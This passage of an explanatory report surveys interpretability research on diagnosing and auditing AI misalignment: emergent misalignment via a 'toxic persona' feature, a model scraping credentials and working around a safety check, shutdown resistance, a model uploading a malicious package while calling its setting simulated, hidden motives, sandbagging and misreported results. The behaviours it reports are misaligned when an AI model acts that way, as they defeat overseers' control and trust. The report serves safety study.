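The same team investigated a case with a more worrying possible explanation. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. It might have planned to deceive the user or simply relied on its own calculation.

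The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then used that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to mislead. They then built an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" already active while the model read the problem. Both the early answer and the tool's result influenced the final report, the early answer more strongly. The graph supports the account of how the model arrived at 491. It provides less evidence about whether the model meant to mislead by not mentioning the discrepancy, and that judgment still rests mostly on where the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception.

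### A persona behind broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it was puzzling because learning to write insecure code does not obviously involve learning to be evil in general.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this effect. They first showed that it was not specific to code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers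 did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

To find it, they used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They then gave 44 test questions to the original and fine-tuned models and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They took about 1,000 features with large increases and steered the model with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Finally, they picked the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

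The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire.

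Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misalignment spreads beyond bad advice.

The steering evidence is limited because the researchers chose these ten features out of 1,000 for their success in steering, and strong steering can produce a behaviour that normally arises in another way. The same features did work across several misaligned models and in both directions, which strengthens the evidence. A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), addresses the problem more directly. Researchers extracted a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then compared the effects of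 intervening on them with those of intervening on matched random directions. This tests whether the persona was already there to cause the change, which a direction extracted from an already misaligned model cannot establish.

The result also extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) covers four models whose weights are public. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models with single features brought them back to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. That fits the persona account, although only a model trained without such stories could show that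 they were necessary.

A developer who watches the toxic persona feature during training could notice misalignment before test questions reveal it. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose noticeably with only 5% bad data, while the model's answers still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the answers at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

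The repair depended much less on the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model they had misaligned with insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and misalignment fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Anyone might have tried training on good data without knowing about personas. But the persona account does suggest why so little data was enough, and why health advice could improve a model misaligned by insecure code.

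Wang and colleagues say that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions. This agrees with the evidence that SAEs are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for detecting a known property. But they call their case relatively straightforward, because they already knew about the fault, an automated grader could easily recognise it, and brief training on narrow data had produced it. They warn that longer and more varied training might require other tools.

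### Why did Claude Mythos Preview take destructive actions?

Anthropic attempted a harder diagnosis in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Early versions of the model sometimes pursued a user's goal by means the user would not have wanted, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting another programmer's work. In a few cases, they also hid what they had done. Anthropic believes the final version does this much less.

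In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign. When the user replied that it had signed changes before, the model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The model may have failed to represent the danger, or it may have represented it and gone ahead anyway.

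The internal evidence favours the latter. A feature for security risks activated when the model first inspected other running programs, and grew stronger during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the supervising program's memory. An early version of the NLA described the plan as a "longshot" and "risky". Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the risk.

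Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A security feature may respond to commands that scrape passwords from memory simply because they involve security, even if the model doesn't represent its actions as wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that neither tool clearly showed that it did. In another episode, an automated safety check blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the NLA's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Someone who looked only at the features might have concluded that the model was knowingly breaking a rule.

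To test what caused the destructive actions, the researchers cut real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to act destructively when it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers then steered it with emotion vectors, derived from stories about characters feeling each emotion, and with persona vectors for traits such as caution.

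The effects of the emotion vectors somewhat surprised Anthropic's researchers. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. "Perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" personas also reduced destructive actions. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think, which gives it more chance to consider the risks.

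The effects of the feature for unsafe and risky code matched its name even less. Strengthening it made the model search for credentials less often, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderately strengthening a feature of this kind increased misbehaviour, and strengthening it further led to refusals.

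Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden act and its badness, so a little of the feature brings the act to mind and a lot triggers refusal. Its researchers cite as support that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity of those three was only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Whatever the explanation, a developer who saw the feature active while the model hunted for credentials and assumed it caused the behaviour would have predicted the wrong effect from strengthening it.

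The researchers also tried to find out how training produced the behaviour. They gave transcripts that led up to misconduct to both the original model and the version after further training, and had each model continue them. Further training had increased cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour, and had modestly reduced destructive actions and deception. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular internal representations. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the features that became more active were not clearly the ones that influenced behaviour when steered.

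Wang and colleagues had anticipated roughly this difficulty. Ranking features by how much their activation rose worked after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, but a similar comparison failed after the long training of a commercial model. In some cases Anthropic succeeded with a much simpler method. It searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced similar actions.

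### When reading the reasoning is enough

If a text search can find a cause that SAEs could not, researchers might do better to start with simple methods. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) is the clearest example. The safety group Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. This looked like evidence of the survival drive that theorists had long feared.

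Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems by repeatedly running a command, then submit its answers. On the third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down. If it obeyed and made the next request, it would never finish its task.

In 1,000 runs, the model made the next request immediately only 7% of the time. This measure is strict because it counts even saving work as resistance. When the user wrote in advance that the model must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, its actions included inspecting the shutdown script, renaming it and trying to make it impossible to run.

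The team then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. So the researchers rewrote the instructions to say that allowing a shutdown took priority over everything else and to clarify which command to run. Compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced, and when they restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in these conditions.

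The team formed a hypothesis from the written reasoning and ran a simple causal test of it, without needing to examine activations. They concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Its larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), found that behaviour across thirteen models depended on the wording and placement of the instruction.

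A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the new prompt had not refuted the worrying explanation, because a model might recognise that staying on is useful for almost any goal and still give more weight to an explicit order. He added that developers cannot write an order against every harmful act a model might find useful. One of the researchers replied that a narrower explanation was enough, namely that the model had a task and shutdown would stop it from completing that task. The critic answered that he feared exactly this kind of reasoning, because a more capable model would apply it more widely.

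Both sides can explain why the model complied fully when given clear instructions, so that result can't settle the disagreement. Internal evidence might help, for example by showing whether the model represents shutdown as an obstacle in many unrelated tasks or only in this one. More varied behavioural tests might also help.

### When the written reasoning misleads

Google DeepMind's approach depends on a model writing down what drives its behaviour. There was no such explanation in the 491 case. In the 2026 security incidents that Anthropic investigated, there was plenty of written reasoning, but it pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

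The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. A faulty setup had connected a hacking exercise to the real internet, and the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. It wrote throughout that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later ran a monitor designed to detect reckless behaviour from a model's reasoning, but the monitor missed this incident because the model had described the targets as simulated in its reasoning.

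Two experiments tested the model's account without using its activations. In one, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

In the other, they replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. So a sincere belief that it was in a simulation cannot fully explain what it did.

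The researchers also examined the model's internals to see whether it had doubts that it did not write down. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions they examined in which the model called its environment simulated, NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. Because NLA descriptions are sometimes false, this figure would be more informative alongside the rate for exercises that really were simulated.

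They also ran the NLA on 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless, and found consistent signs of rationalisation in 4%. Anthropic points out that these signs may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for carrying on, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that text. A related check on another model in the incidents was slightly more informative. The signs appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model carried on with its task, but the researchers found no reliable signs in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

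Even after this case, Anthropic's researchers say they trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them. They found no single root cause in training, but they have a partial remedy, since adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

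## Can an audit find a hidden fault before a model is released?

An auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong with a model that seems to work, whereas the researchers who traced the stray Russian replies already knew which behaviour they had to explain. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* likens an audit before release to a "mulligan", a golfer's second try after a bad shot, because developers can discard a faulty model and train another. Olah wanted them to audit throughout development, with methods that would catch faults reliably.

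How much it helps to replace a faulty model depends on how well the audit detects faults. If developers train the replacement in much the same way, it is about as likely to be faulty as the first model was. A developer who keeps retraining until an audit finds nothing will end up with either a sound model or one whose fault the audit can't detect. To judge which is more likely, developers need to know how often their audits succeed, and the easiest way to measure that is to plant faults in a model and see whether the audits find them.

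Olah's team looked for hidden faults in image classifiers with an auditing game, in which a colleague deliberately tampered with a model. Olah hoped that methods able to catch this tampering would also catch faults that arise by accident.

### A hidden motive in a language model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the game to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a motive instead of a single wrong answer. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model scores some answers too highly, the chatbot can exploit those errors. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that knowingly exploited such errors and hid that it was doing so.

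According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on invented documents about an invented research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were silly, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd habits, not just notice the habits themselves.

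*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model without knowing its fault succeeded. The training data mattered a great deal. Anthropic later explained that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments had worked by helping auditors trace the strange behaviour to the documents that caused it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that doesn't involve the model's internals. An auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

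People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh every time. One of these agents, which questions a model in hundreds of conversations at once, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours in other test models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on the hidden-motive game, Bricken's agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for those documents.

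This can still help a developer, who has the training data, when a fault comes from documents an auditor can find. But the relevant examples may be extremely rare, or no particular examples may be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the invented documents. They gave these tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of its attempts. With other tools, including the SAE, it succeeded in less than 3%.

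In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and read descriptions of the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other odd habits. The NLA helped the agent see why the model had these habits, but didn't help it find many more of them.

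The researchers had some help that a real auditor would lack. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but never the reward model. The planted motive also came with a name and a supposed scientific paper, which probably made it easier to put into words than a motive a model had picked up gradually.

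The agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access tended to assume, wrongly, that the fault had come from the later stages of training, and mostly searched there.

### What automated auditors do with their tools

One planted motive is a narrow test of a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They made four models for each of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, flattery, and cheating on programming tests. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then had either weaker or stronger training to stop it confessing.

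An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The figures below show how much one extra tool helped. For the first three tools, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the fault |
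|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate with these tools was nearly four percentage points lower than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

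Extra information can mislead an auditor and make it perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. SAE features on the model that cheated on programming tests related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool may do well when researchers test it alone and still fail to help an agent reach the right conclusion.

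SAEs did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With SAEs, it succeeded in eight, after features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But forcing the first words of the reply, with prompts from the second model, worked in 15. The agent was a fairly small model, so a more capable one might close some of the gap. AuditBench appeared a few months before NLAs, so its results do not show how NLAs would have compared.

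Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on smaller tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B read English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. It was usually better at identifying the writer's native language when it saw NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the essay itself. The descriptions revealed information that the model had picked up but could not reliably report.

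Another task tested whether the NLA could help explain a model's mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a small square marked the right option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether the answer changed, then checked whether they could have predicted the result from the NLA's description. They improved the NLA by giving it access to several layers and earlier parts of the text, and by rewarding true claims. This raised its scores on most tasks but not on this one, where training beyond the first 100 steps did not help either. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. That would be a serious limit for auditors, who want to know how a model will behave in situations they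 cannot test.

### Accusing a sound model

Every model in AuditBench has a fault, and the agent isn't penalized for making nine wrong guesses. But a developer who audits a new model doesn't know whether it has a fault. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that weren't sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately performing badly to hide an ability, for example on a test of whether a model could help someone do harm.

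One team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly, because it flagged all three sound models and missed one sandbagger. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

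The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single example of a correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the team judged two of the five models correctly. Five judgments by one team are too few to establish an error rate. Removing this fault may be easier than detecting it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers include such training before they test what a model can do.

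Auditors do much better when the fault is not hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a light version of its pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work but had not been trained to hide it. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which sorted all five correctly within two hours. He estimated the chance of sabotage at above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others.

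The automated tester alone would have exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage, but it lost this information when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher succeeded because he read the worst transcripts himself. This audit relied on the models' behaviour and on what they wrote, so interpretability has most to add where neither reveals the fault.

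### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault. The audit detects 15% of such faults, about the best that agents with NLAs achieved without training data, and raises a false alarm for 1% of sound models. The 10% and the 1% are only for illustration, because the NLA experiment did not measure false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

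| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Sound models | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All models | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Of the 976 models that pass, 85 are faulty, so a pass lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that a model is faulty only from 10% to 8.7%. Of the 24 models that set off the alarm, 15 are faulty, so an alarm raises the estimate from 10% to about 62%.

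An alarm is stronger evidence of a fault than a pass is of soundness, because the two results depend on different error rates. An alarm is 15 times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one (15% against 1%), but a pass is nearly as likely from a faulty model (85%) as from a sound one (99%). For a pass to be strong evidence, the audit has to catch almost every fault. With a detection rate of 90%, a pass would lower the chance of a fault to 1.1%. An alarm is informative even if the audit misses most faults, as long as false alarms are rare. If the audit caught 15% of faulty models but also flagged 10% of sound ones, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of a fault only to about 14%.

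An alarm also gives investigators something to follow up, which a pass does not. They can try to reproduce the behaviour or look for its source in the training data, as they did with the stray Russian replies.

Repeating a weak audit may not make up for its weakness, because repeated audits tend to miss the same faults. If ten audits failed independently, together they would catch about 80% of faults, and a model that passed all ten would have an estimated 2.4% chance of being faulty. They would also wrongly flag nearly 10% of sound models. But audits may share a blind spot. One AuditBench model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated other users normally, and none of the tools that read its internals helped the agent discover this. Running those tools ten times would probably not have helped.

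By 2025 Nanda doubted that interpretability would ever show that a highly capable model was free of deception. He had once been convinced by the usual argument that a deceptive AI can easily say the right things but would struggle to fake its thoughts. He now thought that people who made this argument judged behavioural tests more strictly than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss features and make errors, and researchers have no record of a model's true thoughts to check the results against. Besides some tidy mechanisms, models seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception, and a clever enough model might learn to hide its thoughts from the tools.

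Nanda did not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to make superintelligent AI highly reliable, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was tentative about this, because a great many AIs doing research at once might find methods that people have not. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. It helps only if it catches faulty models that the others miss. For example, if behavioural tests catch 58 of 100 faulty models, an interpretability tool that catches 15% of the remaining 42 adds about six. He also thought that AI systems well short of superintelligence could be dangerous and would be easier to check.

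### Whether a feature can be dangerous in itself

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, objects to the plan of listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones, because an auditor with a perfect list might still not know which ones to worry about. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or may just be good at recognising guns. He compares features to atoms, since it is hard to tell from a substance's atoms whether it is poisonous. The dangerous properties of a model are broad abilities, such as hacking or understanding its own situation, and these may consist of harmless parts, like knowing the date and what the user needs.

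Some of the later evidence supports him. When researchers strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model searched for credentials less often, which the feature's label would not have suggested. In the hidden-motive game, the SAE's chocolate feature was harmless, and the fault was in the reason for the chocolate. However, OpenAI's researchers found a single "toxic persona" feature that could make GPT-4o broadly misaligned or help to repair it. They changed the feature to see what happened, as well as considering its label. Tests like these can make a feature evidence against a model, but a suspicious label is only a reason to run them.

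Segerie also quotes an argument by Hubinger that is harder to answer. A deceptive model does not have to think about deception during an audit. A robot that cleans a factory has no plans for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plans to do so, even if it would seize power given the chance. Its activations would then contain no such plan for any tool to find. The planted motive was easier to find because training had taught the model to act on it in dozens of ordinary situations. NLA descriptions sometimes mentioned it even when the auditor asked a general question.

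Segerie predicted in 2023 that any company that announced it had discovered deception in a model would more likely have found it by ordinary prompting than by interpretability alone. AuditBench is consistent with this, since its best tools worked through prompts.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. The rates apply to real audits only if faults that arise by accident are about as hard to find, and there are reasons to think they could be either easier or harder.

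Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that brief training on one narrow subject changes a small part of a model in ways that are easy to interpret. A fault that developed over months of varied training might be spread across more of the model. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions when an auditor supplied the first words of a reply, but this technique might not work on a model that became a saboteur some other way. Taylor and colleagues suspect that hidden ability is easier to bring out in a password-locked model than in one that underperforms for its own reasons.

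These tests may also be too hard. The sandbaggers in that game had learned to underperform without needing to reason about it in writing, and a team of people had designed them to defeat the auditors. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to think it through in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. Even within AuditBench, how a fault was planted made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. A detection rate of 15% or 58% therefore depends on the tool, the auditor and how the faults were planted, so a developer can't assume it will hold for a new model.

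Audits of real models avoid this problem, but there is no complete list of faults to check the results against. Bazzani and Mossing mention an example from Claude Opus 4.8's training, in which NLA descriptions sometimes suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would score it, though neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. Such findings show that the tools can detect faults nobody planted, but not how many they missed.

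### Audits in release decisions

Anthropic's 2026 documents show how one company uses such imperfect audits. The findings on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview come closest to Olah's second try. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a test in which the model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it was not supposed to read. It then reported a range chosen to be "tight but not implausibly tight". NLA descriptions indicated it thought an exact answer would look suspicious. The final version seemed to behave better. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its task by improper means and had no separate hidden goal.

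Anthropic cited that model's capabilities as its reason for not releasing it to the general public. The audit had found it to be the company's best-aligned model so far. But Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats its audit much as the calculation suggests a weak test should be treated. It argues that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Three of its four supporting claims concern how likely such a fault was to begin with. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce faults, and the training these models received. Only the fourth rests on the alignment assessment. For faults that appear only in certain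 situations, which an audit could more easily miss, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Audits also rely heavily on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had rated "very low", and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison is reasonable if the earlier rating was right, but later audits could also miss a fault that the first one missed.

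Incidents outside the audit later led Anthropic to raise its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one such incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a hacking exercise. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's announcement of those models, had reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in the automated assessment.

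By November the company had made interpretability a routine part of the audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readings connect an internal state to something the model did. One such state is the model's belief that it is being tested, which can distort the rest of the audit. cheema complains that the company does not estimate how much that belief changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

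Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk as low. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, though he thinks such ratings are "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a great deal of data and then relies on judgment rather than a formula. He adds that the judgment is usually good.

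## Can networks be built to be understandable from the start?

Researchers use diagnosis and auditing tools to work out what a network learned after engineers have trained it for performance. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is the wrong approach wherever a model's mistakes could seriously harm people. She wants developers to build models that people can follow without a separate explanation.

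### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the two matched on every input, nobody would need the original, so a useful explanation has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and its user can't tell which.

An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can still be wrong about the reasons for them. US courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal record. Attribution graphs carry a similar risk because they describe a stand-in for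 the network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs on the original network.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models have to be opaque. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made significant gains by interpreting the results and then correcting the data.

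Most of this evidence comes from data tables in which each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age. A chatbot's input is text, and nobody has found a short list of rules that would let a program hold a conversation. Rudin's warning about explanations also applies to language models, but researchers would have to build an understandable language model to find out whether it could also perform well.

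Olah's hope for deliberate design, which he compared to the structural analysis of bridges, requires less, because engineers could use even a partial understanding of today's networks to design the next ones. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* adds that if such engineers can design better networks than automated search can, AI will advance faster, but the whole field will have a practical reason to understand its networks. Neither effect will follow if automated search remains better.

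### Concepts named in advance

The most direct way to make a network understandable is to choose its concepts for it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this for a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The first part of the network turns an image into scores for ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second part predicts the severity of the arthritis from these scores alone, so the named concepts form a bottleneck that every prediction has to pass through.

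Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. If g is the first part of the network and f the second, one version of the training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the final answer, and the second adds up the errors in the concepts. A larger λ gives more weight to getting the concepts right.

A user can correct a model like this. Suppose the second part has learned the formula severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × spurs + 0.9 × narrowing. For one knee, the first part gives bone spurs a score of 2 and narrowing a score of 1, so the predicted severity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.3. A radiologist sees that the spur is actually a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 1.1. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the model became substantially more accurate than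 an ordinary network.

They also tested the method on photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. Without any corrections, the errors were:

| Model | X-ray grading (typical error in grade) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

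The bottleneck did not hurt performance on X-rays but made the bird classifier clearly worse. However, the bottleneck models got only about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. This supports Rudin's preference for designing networks to be understandable, since an ordinary network may not represent the concepts people care about in a simple form that a tool could find later.

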